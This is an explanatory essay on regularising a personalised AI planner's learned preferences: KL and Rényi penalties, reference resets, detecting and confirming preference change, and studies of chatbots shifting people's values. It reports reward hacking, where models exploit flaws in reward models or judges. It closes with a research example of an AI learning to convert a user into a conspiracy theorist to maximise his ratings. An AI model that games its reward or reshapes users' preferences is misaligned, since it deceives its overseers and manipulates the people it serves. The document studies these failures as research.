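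To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, one small and one with seven billion parameters. Scores for ordinary chatbot text looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, but it was unclear whether the larger model's scores for random strings were light-tailed or heavy-tailed. They also searched for strings that the larger model overrated. The highest-scoring one got 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chatbot's usual text. But the chatbot was so unlikely to write it that using it 1% of the time would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by only about 0.02. So catastrophic Goodhart doesn't look like an immediate danger for these models, although the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible strings.

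A milder failure is still common. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found in 2023 that as a policy moved away from its starting point, the learned reward kept rising while the score from a better reward model peaked and then fell. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this happens because the reward model's error and the true value aren't independent. They are almost certainly dependent for the evening planner, because a reward model trained on her choices overrates tempting plans in particular, which do least for her health.

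### Other measures of distance

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing KL with the Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order $\alpha$ greater than 1:

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

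As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. At higher orders, the power heavily penalizes giving any answer many times more often than the reference does. Setting $\alpha$ to 2 closes the loophole, because the three heavy-tailed changes in the table above then have divergences of about 1.2, 82 and 972 nats.

Under a Rényi limit of order 2, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by how far the answer's reward exceeds a threshold, and drops answers below the threshold. An enormous reward therefore raises an answer's probability much less than it would under the exponential weighting that a KL limit produces. For a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi budget keeps the gain in learned reward finite, though it doesn't guarantee that any of that gain is a real improvement.

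Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments on small language models. Since ordinary reward models seem to be light-tailed, they created heavy tails by raising the scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs. With a KL penalty, the learned reward kept climbing while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, the stronger model's score rose and levelled off. They saw the same contrast when they trained a model to produce token sequences that exploit a reward model's weaknesses. However, "true quality" here means the score from another reward model. Also, Rényi divergence is never smaller than KL at these orders, and they kept β at 1 throughout the comparison, so part of the benefit may have come simply from a stronger penalty.

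There are many other options. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, give the best policy for a whole family of divergences. The solution again multiplies each reference probability by some function of the reward, and the choice of divergence determines how steeply that function rises. Here is what three of their penalties do to the two plans when β is 1:

| Penalty | Evenings with television, lead of 1 | Evenings with television, lead of 5 |
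| --- | --- | --- |
| KL from the reference | 54% | 98% |
| KL with the two policies swapped | 55% | 87% |
| KL plus a chi-squared term | 37% | 66% |

The chi-squared term is the average squared difference between 1 and the ratio of new to old probability, so it penalizes large increases heavily. All three shares still approach 100% as the lead grows, but the penalties differ in how much reward that takes.

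### Restraining the policy doesn't correct the reward

None of the penalties discussed so far changes the reward model. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) object in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that limits on divergence suppress useful improvement as well as harmful change, and distract from the question of what the system should be optimising. For example, if the evening planner's reward model treats temptation as preference, a larger β means less television but doesn't correct the model's error about what the user wants.

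Their alternative changes the reward signal. It seeks the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best available policy, across all reward functions close to the learned one. This adds a bonus for answers that the reward model scores highly but the policy seldom gives. The method's peak score from a separate reward model was 1.43, compared with 1.27 and 1.20 for two standard training methods. But every method they tested could get worse after drifting too far from the initial model, so training still needed a stopping point even with the corrected reward.

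Other experiments show that a KL penalty can fail to help, or do harm. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a language model learned to exploit weaknesses in the model that graded its answers, and penalties with β between 0.001 and 0.1 did little to prevent this. In one case in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training was already reducing the share of wrong answers that an automatic checker missed. Raising β to 0.3 cancelled that improvement and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because it pulled the model back towards the reference model's mixture of good and bad answers.

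Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, explain why no setting of β can be reliably safe. The penalty contains no information about which answers are right, so it pulls towards the reference whether or not the reference is better. Suppose training has raised exercise from the reference's 70% of evenings to 85%. The penalty pulls it back towards 70%, which is good for a user who would rather watch television and bad for one who meant what she declared. Extra information about correctness helps. Moya and colleagues check a sample of answers and use the results to steer training away from errors that the automatic reward accepts. In their language-model experiment, this reversed a decline in correctness. For the planner, the user's morning-after ratings could provide this information.

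Some developers have dropped the KL penalty, which slows training and may not improve the result. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite the teams behind the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo, which left it out for tasks where a fixed rule computes the reward, such as checking the answer to a maths problem. Ackermann and colleagues warn that leaving it out is riskier when the reward comes from a learned model or from a language model acting as judge. A fixed rule can check whether a user exercised twice this week, but not whether she had a good evening.

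They propose a different safeguard for such cases. Exploits often occur where a small change in the model causes a large change in reward, so the safeguard penalises this sensitivity instead of distance. It outperformed a KL penalty across their experiments, but they don't show that it prevents a model from settling on answers where the reward is wrong but changes only gradually. A reward model that has wrongly learned a preference from months of television is probably wrong in this way.

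### A reference that leaves out the declaration

All of these methods need a reference model, and in personal assistants the choice of reference matters more than the choice of divergence. Wu and colleagues note that the reference is typically the model after *supervised fine-tuning*, in which developers train it to imitate good example answers. According to *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025), the penalty reduces the risk that further training will make the model produce nonsense. Such a reference preserves fluent writing and a habit of following instructions, but it contains no information about a particular user's stated priorities.

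The training objective of a personalised model makes this visible. *Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, starts by rearranging the formula for the best policy to give the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\ln Z$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a request, so it cancels in a comparison of two answers. The ratios of a model's probabilities to the reference's therefore imply how much more reward one answer earns than another. When β is 1, the planner proposes television on 54% of evenings. Television is then 1.79 times as likely as in the reference and exercise 0.66 times as likely, which implies that television's reward is 1 higher than exercise's. Under the standard model of such comparisons, the chance that the user prefers television is $\sigma(1)$, or 73%, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. DPO adjusts the model until these implied chances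 fit the choices people made.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, adapted this into P-DPO, the method with which Kirk and colleagues later trained their personalised Llama. For a user $u$ who preferred answer $y_1$ to $y_2$, training raises

$$\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x,u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x,u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right)$$

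A companion term of the same form replaces the user's identifier with a generic one, so that the model can also serve users it doesn't know. The input $u$ can include the user's own description of her preferences. It appears in the numerators, for the personalised model, but not in the denominators, for the reference model. The personalised model can therefore use her description, but β controls how far it moves from a model that never received it. In Kirk and colleagues' version, the personalised model received only an identifier for each participant, though each had written two to five sentences on how an AI should behave.

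The penalty weighted by β therefore discourages following the user's stated priorities as well as departing from them. With her stated priorities and a temperature of 0.1, the evening planner would propose television on 11% of evenings. That policy is 0.10 nats from a general model that proposes it on 30%. A policy that proposes television on 52% of evenings is about the same distance from the general model, so it receives about the same penalty, even though it does roughly the opposite of what she asked.

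A moderate β may also restrict the model very little. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, three of ten simulated users always preferred the shorter of two summaries. After training, the model gave those three users empty replies, although the training data contained none. Li and colleagues count this as a success, since an empty reply is the logical extreme of what these users "wanted". But it also shows how little KL regularization can do when a user's choices are perfectly consistent. If someone picks the same option every time, fitting her choices exactly requires an infinite reward gap between the options, and no finite β can prevent the model from moving toward that extreme. A user who accepted television every time her planner offered it would push the planner toward a similar extreme.

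### Putting the declaration into the reference

A developer could instead give the general model the user's declaration $d$ and use the result, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,d)$, as the reference. It would still write fluently, because it is the same model with a longer prompt. Suppose it follows her declared priorities and proposes television on 11% of evenings. With β at 1, the learned reward then has these effects:

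| Reference | Television before training | With a lead of 1 | With a lead of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General model | 30% | 54% | 98% |
| General model given her declaration | 11% | 25% | 95% |
| Both, with equal weight | 19% | 38% | 97% |

The last row uses two half-strength KL penalties, which amounts to using a geometric average of the two references. A developer might choose this if the longer prompt made the model's answers worse in other ways.

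When the reference includes her declaration, β sets how heavily the planner is penalized for departing from what she asked for. If she has made few choices, or β is large, the planner defaults to her priorities rather than to a generic evening. A modest reward advantage for television no longer changes which plan the planner proposes most often, but a large one still does, so she would also need a bounded reward or a hard limit. The reference would also inherit the general model's interpretation of her words, including any tendency to classify an evening on the sofa as healthy.

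No published system appears to deliberately anchor a personalised model to the user's declared priorities in this way, though the idea is simple enough that one may exist. Some systems come close. *EXACT* (2026) personalises answers by adding explicit attributes to the prompt, which produces the kind of policy that could serve as this reference, but it measures that policy's departure from the model without the attributes, as is usual. *MIRROR* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to match its own predictions from a prompt that also contains the answer the user actually wrote. That target is specific to the user, but it comes from her writing and not from anything she declared.

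The nearest case may be a baseline that Li and colleagues trained with ordinary DPO on the ratings in PRISM, with each person's stated preferences and demographics in the input. The paper doesn't specify whether the reference model received the same input, which would have conditioned it on the declaration. P-DPO's answers beat the baseline's in 62% to 66% of comparisons. GPT-4o judged the comparisons in the role of each user, on 76 samples from 20 people, so it remains unclear which model the people themselves would have preferred.

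## When should the reference point itself move?

A hard limit of 0.1 keeps the evening planner's learned weights close to a reference point, so the limit's effect depends on where that point is. If the point never moves, the planner will eventually hold its user to priorities she has dropped. Using each month's learned weights as the next month's reference point avoids this but removes nearly all of the protection against drift.

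Suppose no weight may move more than 0.1 in a month, and the user's behaviour keeps pointing to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5:

| | Health | Family | Entertainment | Largest change since last month | Largest change since her declaration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declared priorities | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | – | – |
| Month 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Month 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Month 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

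Every update stays within the limit, but television's weight rises above that of exercise in the second month, and after the third month the planner has the same weights it would have had with no limit. With re-centring, the limit restricts how fast the weights change but not how far they move in total, so an engineer who checked only the latest update would find nothing wrong.

A soft pull loses its effect in the same way. With a fixed reference point, the squared penalty with λ at 2 holds the weight on health at 0.4 indefinitely. If the reference point moves every month, the weight moves a third of the remaining distance to 0.2 each time, falling to 0.40, 0.33, 0.29 and so on.

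### Resetting the reference in KL regularization

Some developers move the reference on purpose when they train language models. In a *reference reset*, they replace the reference model with the current model partway through training and then carry on. Ackermann and colleagues work out what this does to a KL penalty. Each round multiplies the reference probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, as before, so after a reset the next round applies the same factor again:

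$$\pi_2 \propto \pi_1\, e^{r/\beta} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{2r/\beta}, \qquad \pi_k \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{kr/\beta} = \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/(\beta/k)}$$

So $k$ rounds at β have the same best policy as one round at $\beta/k$, and four rounds with β at 2 allow everything that a single round with β at 0.5 allows. Take the planner whose general model proposes television on 30% of evenings, with a reward model that scores television 1 point higher than exercise:

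| Round, with β at 2 | Evenings with television | Divergence from the latest reference, in nats | Divergence from the original, in nats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 41% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 54% | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 66% | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 76% | 0.02 | 0.45 |

The four small divergences add up to 0.11 nats, a quarter of the true distance from the original. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, so adding up the rounds would badly underestimate how far the policy had moved.

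Despite this, resets can improve a model. Ackermann and colleagues trained small language models to summarise Reddit posts, using a stronger reward model as a proxy for true quality. Summaries from the smallest model in one family beat the reference summaries 78% of the time with resets and 62% with a fixed KL penalty. Resets did clearly better in two of the other three comparisons and about the same in the third. Simply lowering β didn't work as well as resets, and neither did lowering it in steps (β, β/2, β/3 and so on), even though the steps lead to the same policies in theory. The learned reward was about the same with and without resets, but the true reward was much higher with them.

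They argue that resets do indirectly what their own safeguard does. A long round lets the model reach a region where the reward is less sensitive to small changes and tends to be more accurate, and the reset then keeps the model near that region. But in a second set of experiments, on following general instructions, resets did no better than an ordinary KL penalty at two of three model sizes.

These results are a good reason to reset a reference that nobody wants to keep. The starting model for those summaries won only 18% of its comparisons, so training was meant to move away from it. But the evening planner's user wants to keep her declaration, at least until she says otherwise. The planner's developers could reset the reference for how it writes and keep the one for her priorities unchanged.

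### How often people change

How often a reference point should move depends on how often people's preferences actually change. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Every two weeks, participants described a new experience they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the 470 experiences that went ahead, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

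That is a lot of movement for two weeks, and some of it is probably noise. People rarely give identical ratings twice, and the figure isn't compared with one for people who had no such event. The participants were also unusual, since 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. Broad statements seem to last longer, as most PRISM participants still endorsed theirs almost two years later. A user's taste in restaurants may need updating several times a year, but her ranking of health above entertainment much less often.

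### Three skipped workouts

Suppose the planner's user sometimes skips a workout she had planned. She skips with probability 0.4 if her priorities haven't changed and 0.8 if she now cares less about health. Before it processes her recent record, the planner assigns a 5% probability to this change.

Each skip is twice as likely if she has changed, so it doubles the odds. After $n$ skips in a row, the odds of a change are

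$$\frac{0.05}{0.95}\times\left(\frac{0.8}{0.4}\right)^n = \frac{2^n}{19}$$

After three skips, the odds that she has changed are 8 to 19, or a probability of 30%. After five, they are 32 to 19, or 63%, and it takes nine skips to pass 95%. A completed workout counts for more than a skip, because it is three times as likely if she hasn't changed as if she has. Five skips and one workout bring the probability down to 36%.

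*Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences* (2026) applies a related idea to chat histories. It scores each earlier message by a *Bayes factor*, which here measures how much seeing that message raises the likelihood a model gives to the right reply. On long histories with many changing preferences, this method picked more useful messages than a search for similar wording did.

The workout calculation treats each skip as separate evidence. If one bad cold caused all five, they should count as roughly one skip, and the probability of a change is then about 10%.

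More evidence doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because other causes can produce the same record. She may have injured her knee. Or she may be responding to the planner itself, if it keeps mentioning television. Suppose each of these also starts at 5% and also raises the chance of a skip to 0.8:

| Explanation | Before | After 5 skips | After 20 skips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She has changed her priorities | 5% | 28% | 33% |
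| She is injured | 5% | 28% | 33% |
| The planner's suggestions are keeping her at home | 5% | 28% | 33% |
| Nothing has changed | 85% | 15% | 0% |

The planner soon becomes certain that something has changed, but the probability that she has changed her mind never passes a third. Each explanation calls for a different response: new priorities, a pause until her knee heals, or fewer mentions of television. Other records can help a little, such as whether she has also stopped walking to work or whether the skips follow the planner's own messages, but the simplest way to find out is to ask her.

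### Rules that wait for more evidence

Many systems handle uncertainty about change by setting a high threshold for evidence. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) builds simulated users from more than a million anonymised social media interactions, almost two thirds of which were skipped posts. It never infers anything from a single skip, because the person may just have been busy. An explicit action, such as a like, counts as one point of support for a preference, and an implicit one, such as a lingering view, as half a point. A lasting preference needs 20 points if the evidence is explicit and 50 if it is implicit, while a short-term interest, such as planning a trip, needs only three.

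They chose these thresholds to suit their data, which had thousands of interactions per person each month. The evening planner gets one evening of data a day. At half a point per evening, reaching 50 points would take more than three months, even if every evening supported the same conclusion.

PaperFlow, which recommends scientific papers, acts much sooner. A new topic must supply at least two of the papers a reader selects within a three-day window, make up at least 30% of them, and lead the next topic by at least one paper. The signal must also last two consecutive days. PaperFlow adds 0.15 to a score each time this evidence appears and subtracts 0.05 when it is missing. When the score reaches 0.30, PaperFlow starts to shift the profile.

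Wang and colleagues compared this with a version whose profile never changes. The fixed profile did better on their hidden relevance labels, scoring 57.8 out of 100 against 55.3. The adaptive one matched the simulated readers' later selections slightly better, scoring 70.9 against 69.6. That advantage is doubtful because the simulation bases the selections partly on PaperFlow's own ranking and on whether a paper matches the new topic. In a pilot with five graduate students, the reading rate was 34% with PaperFlow and 27% with a fixed profile, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

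A rule this quick is sensible for research papers, where a wrong guess only means that the reader sees a few dull abstracts. If the evening planner used it for goals, a weekend of watching films could start to lower the weight it gives to health. A slower rule would make fewer such mistakes, but it still couldn't distinguish a user who is injured from one whose priorities have changed.

### When people want an assistant to ask

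Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested whether people want an assistant to check before it acts on an old preference. They wrote 500 dialogues in five languages. In some the user's preference was settled, in some later remarks made it doubtful, and in others new evidence contradicted it. For example, a user who says she likes savoury food later mentions exploring local bakeries, and later still says she has come to enjoy something sweet. Three annotators judged each dialogue and picked the reply they preferred:

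| The assistant's reply | Settled preference | Doubtful | Contradicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acts on the old preference | 90% | 9% | 6% |
| Asks for missing information | 2% | 27% | 20% |
| Checks whether the preference still holds | 2% | 28% | 25% |
| Offers options without committing | 4% | 27% | 23% |
| Switches to the new preference | 1% | 10% | 26% |

Even when new evidence contradicted the old preference, annotators chose a reply that simply switched only about a quarter of the time. Almost half the time, they chose one that asked or checked. However, they were judging other people's conversations and didn't have to live with an assistant that asked questions every week.

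Dey and colleagues then had eight language models write their own replies. The models used a suitable approach in 83% of cases where the preference was settled, but in only 37% where it was in doubt and 48% where it had been contradicted, mostly because they kept acting on the old preference. They could usually recognise a suitable reply, picking one from a list in 82% to 90% of cases. When told which approach to use, they followed it 95% of the time.

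General instructions helped much less. Explaining the approaches, giving examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning tended to make the models hesitant in every situation, even when the preference was settled. Training that rewarded the models for matching people's choices in each situation worked better. It raised four smaller models' share of suitable replies from 48% to about 66%. For the evening planner, these results suggest that an ordinary program can count the evidence and decide when to ask, while the language model only words the question.

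### One sentence from the user

HorizonBench also tests whether models notice when a user's preferences change. Its 4,245 questions concern simulated users, each with six months of conversation. A life event changes a user's preferences, and the user mentions the event but not the new preference. In one case, a user who liked Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and prefers direct frameworks. The model must choose which of five replies suits the user's current preference. One of the other replies usually fits the old preference.

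The best of 25 models was right 52.8% of the time. Li and colleagues made the questions hard on purpose by keeping only those that five models got wrong without the history. All 25 models picked the outdated option more often than they would have if their mistakes were spread evenly, but only slightly on average, in 29% of wrong answers instead of 25%.

In a further test on 200 of the questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 63.5% with the full history. Giving them only the relevant conversations didn't help, but adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores from 27% to 49% and from 58% to 69%. One answer from the user therefore helped more than a better search of her past conversations.

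The benchmark also assumes that an event determines what the user now wants. When three people inferred the new preference from the event, their majority answer matched the benchmark's on 87% of 60 sampled questions, so the inferences are reasonable. But a real chief executive might still enjoy a Socratic discussion, and then an assistant that switched away from it without asking would get her preference wrong.

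Assistants are poor at knowing when to ask. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on a series of tasks, such as ordering food and booking travel, for 56 simulated users whose preferences appeared, disappeared and changed along the way. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed about half the tasks on average and succeeded on all four attempts at only a third of them. Some tasks required the agent to notice missing information and get it by asking the user or looking it up. Claude models scored 27.4 on these and 46.0 on ordinary ones, and DeepSeek's models showed a similar gap.

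An assistant that knows the right preference may still fail to act on it. When Chen and colleagues gave the agents the users' true preferences, the best model families still scored only a little over 50. So after the evening planner's user confirms a change, something has to check that the next week's plans reflect it.

### An exception is not a change

A user can also temporarily want something that goes against her priorities without having changed them. Assistants handle these exceptions badly. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models know when to ignore a remembered preference. In one example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to help her sleep. When the preference didn't apply, people correctly ignored it 86% of the time, while four language models did so 6% to 38% of the time.

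Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at this, but their results don't show a clear trend. GPT-5 scored 12% and GPT-4.1 scored 28%, but the smallest model scored lowest of all. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants apply a user's preferences in messages to third parties, where those preferences may be inappropriate. Similarly, the models that followed stored preferences most closely also misapplied them more often. Feng and colleagues found a partial remedy. Having models first reason about why a user would phrase a request as she did fixed about 80% of the bad cases they had collected from a commercial assistant.

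An assistant that can't make exceptions leads people to change their settings, which moves the reference point. If a planner schedules the gym even on the user's birthday, she may lower the weight on health just to get a film that night, and then forget to restore it. A "just for tonight" button would avoid this, provided the planner didn't count those evenings as evidence that her priorities had changed.

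### A procedure for updating the declaration

The planner could let its learned weights adapt within the limit, and move the reference point only when the user agrees:

1. Wait until the evidence passes a threshold, such as a 60% chance that something has changed. Leave out exceptions and evenings when the planner had itself suggested television, and count a run of skips with one obvious cause as a single skip.
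2. Ask what happened, without assuming the answer. "Should I plan for more television?" offers only one explanation. "You've skipped the last five workouts. What would you like me to do?" could come with options to change her priorities, pause workouts until a date she picks, or keep the plan as it is. Sunday morning is a better time to ask than nine in the evening, when she is already on the sofa.
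3. If she wants new priorities, show her next week's plan under both the old and the new ones, and ask her to confirm. If she doesn't reply, change nothing.
4. Record the date, the old and new priorities, the evidence and the wording of the question. Show the total change since her first declaration too, so that three agreed steps of 0.1 appear as a fall from 0.5 to 0.2.
5. Let her undo the change at any time. This should also clear the evidence behind it, or the planner might ask the same question again the next day.

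After she confirms, the limit of 0.1 is measured from the new priorities. A pause for an injury ends on a set date and does not change the weights.

An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, propose several refinements for assistants in the home but don't test them. An assistant should explain the evidence behind a suggestion, for example that the user accepted it on the last three workdays, instead of reporting that it is 72% confident. The user could then reply "not true for me" or "only when I am alone". They also want assistants to distinguish a lack of data from varied tastes. If the planner's user likes swimming and cycling equally, more questions won't reveal a favourite, so the planner should stop asking and alternate between them.

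The user's confirmation is good but imperfect evidence, since talking to an AI can itself shift her answer. She may also agree just to stop being asked.

### The price of asking

The main cost of this procedure is interruption, and the threshold controls how much of it there is. Suppose the user plans two workouts a week and the planner asks once whenever a run of skips reaches a set length. With the same probabilities as before, and no injuries or other causes, the results are:

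| Ask after | Chance that she has changed | Needless questions a year if she hasn't | Average wait for the question if she has |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 skips in a row | 30% | 3.9 | 2.4 weeks |
| 5 skips in a row | 63% | 0.6 | 5 weeks |
| 9 skips in a row | 96% | 0.02 | 16 weeks |

Five seems reasonable for a goal she cares about. She would get a needless question less than once a year, and the planner would detect a real change in about a month. Waiting for near certainty would mean four months of workouts she no longer wants. A needless question takes her a few seconds to answer, but a mistaken automatic change could undo the help she asked for without her noticing.

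Needless questions become more frequent as the number of preferences grows. Li and colleagues tracked 52 everyday preferences. If each produced 0.6 needless questions a year, the user would get about one every 12 days, on top of the useful ones. It therefore makes sense to use the procedure only for declared goals and let the planner silently learn everyday preferences, such as which cuisine she likes. An and colleagues suggest letting users set an "asking budget". With a limit of one question a month, the planner would have to choose the question most likely to change its plans.

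Besides being annoying, frequent questions could wrongly lower the weight on health. If the planner asks only after skipped workouts, her answers can lower that weight but never raise it. Suppose she hasn't changed, but one time in ten she is tired enough to agree to a lower weight anyway. With a threshold of three skips, the chance of this happening at least once in a year is about a third, and with a threshold of five it is about 6%. The planner should be just as ready to ask when she exercises more than she said she would.

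It could also ask her to review her priorities every six months, regardless of her record. This would be a small burden and would reveal changes that her choices can't. For example, if she has come to care more about family but the planner seldom proposes an evening with them, she has few chances to show it.

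## What if the assistant changes the person's priorities?

A limit measured from the user's declaration can't detect a change in the user's priorities, because her declaration and the learned weights can move together. Suppose the evening planner may not move any weight more than 0.1 from her declared priorities, and she reviews those priorities every six months. Between reviews, the planner keeps mentioning a new television series. She lowers health from 0.5 to 0.4 at the first review and to 0.3 at the second. The planner's weight on health falls from 0.4 to 0.3 and then to 0.2, staying 0.1 below her declared weight.

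She answered sincerely and confirmed every change, and the planner's learned preferences always stayed within the limit. A dated record of her priorities would show the fall, but not whether she changed her mind on her own or because of the planner's influence.

### A ten-minute conversation

Talking to an AI can change how people rank their values even when nobody intends it to. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults complete three rounds of the same exercise. In each round, participants read a stranger's dilemma, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay with a partner, and wrote advice. They then filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

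In the second round, 150 of them first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The models had instructions to help people reason without advocating any value or recommending an action. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

Compared with the readers, people who had talked to a model moved towards personal focus (values like ambition and independence) and away from social focus (values like tradition and concern for others). The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, and was in the same direction for all three models. Most of it came from higher ratings for ambition and status, while raw ratings for concern for others barely changed. How much people liked or trusted the model didn't predict how far they moved.

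By the end of the third round, which had a new dilemma and no AI, the difference between those who had talked to a model and the readers had almost disappeared. That round took only about six minutes, so the effect faded quickly. Part of the effect may have come from extra time to think, since those who talked to a model took nearly four minutes longer than the readers in the second round.

### Changes that last longer

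Other experiments have found shifts that lasted for weeks. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) told a chatbot to change the moral judgments of 53 young adults. Participants rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative, and then discussed some of them with the chatbot. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Participants found this persuasive chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one.

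The chatbot argued for lowering high ratings and raising low ones, but extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway when people rate again. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses rule this out as the explanation for the changes. Their neutral condition is a weak check on it, though, because its average rating started near the middle.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with a chatbot that reasoned either from rules or from consequences. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in inclination to follow rules and 0.98 in inclination to weigh consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

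Both of these chatbots had a position to argue for, which may be why their effects lasted. Both experiments retested people on the same cases they had discussed, so some participants may simply have remembered their conclusions. Rahman and colleagues used a new dilemma each time and asked about general values. The evening planner is closer to the first two experiments in this respect, since it discusses the same three goals with its user for months and then asks her about them.

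Ordinary use can also change what people say they want. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or with another participant, then randomly assigned them to a five-minute chat with one or the other. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. This looks as if the AI won people over, but the choices they made beforehand suggest otherwise:

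| Talked to | Chose an AI beforehand | Would choose an AI next time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An AI | 68% | 70% |
| A human stranger | 62% | 46% |

Most of the gap came from people who talked to a stranger and became more willing to do so again.

A month-long experiment that Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI is better evidence that AI use itself changes preferences. They asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and randomly assigned them a type of topic. Before and after, the 981 people in the final sample said whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues:

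| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI, day 1 | Would choose an AI, day 28 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Anything they liked | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |
| Everyone | 25.4% | 31.9% |

Over the same month, the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%, though people could choose both a human and AI. The groups started at different levels, but the differences between topics remained after Shi and colleagues adjusted for initial preferences. The preference for AI also rose more among people whose chatbot more often validated their feelings, but this is a correlation and may not be causal.

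The experiment measured only what people said they would do, not whom they actually turned to. It also took its last measurement on day 28, so it doesn't show whether the change outlasted the daily chats. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* gives some reason to think repetition matters. In that 2025 study, interest in future AI companionship rose by 5.83 percentage points among people who talked to a relationship-seeking AI, but a single exposure had no effect a month later.

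### When to ask, and who should ask

Rahman and colleagues recommend measuring a user's values before the interaction, independently of it, or after a delay. The evening planner would therefore ask about the user's priorities at the start of a session, before proposing anything. The question could come from a plain form with fixed wording or from a separate program that gains nothing from the answer. If the user wants to change a priority, the planner could ask again a few days later and make the change only if both answers agree.

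The second answer would reveal a shift that fades within minutes, but probably not one that built up over a month of daily use. To detect slower influence, the company could switch off the television reminders for a random half of its users and compare the two halves' declared priorities six months later. With 1,000 users in each half and a standard deviation of 0.15 in individual changes, an average difference of 0.03 in the weight on health would be easy to detect. This experiment could show that the reminders change people's priorities in general, but not whether they had changed any particular user's.

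### Preferences that an AI can alter

The usual mathematics of reinforcement learning has no place for this kind of influence. It describes a system that moves through a series of states and collects rewards according to one fixed formula. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace this with a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, in which the person's preferences can change along with everything else:

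$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

The transition function gives the probability of the next state of the world, $s_{t+1}$, and the next set of preferences, $\theta_{t+1}$, given the current state and preferences and the system's action $a_t$. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so the same evening can be good under one set of preferences and bad under another. A system influences a person if her preferences evolve differently than they would if it did nothing.

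In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially doesn't want to see them and rates the first exposure −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so he rates each later one +100. If the AI is trained to maximize the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, its best strategy over three or more steps is to convert him.

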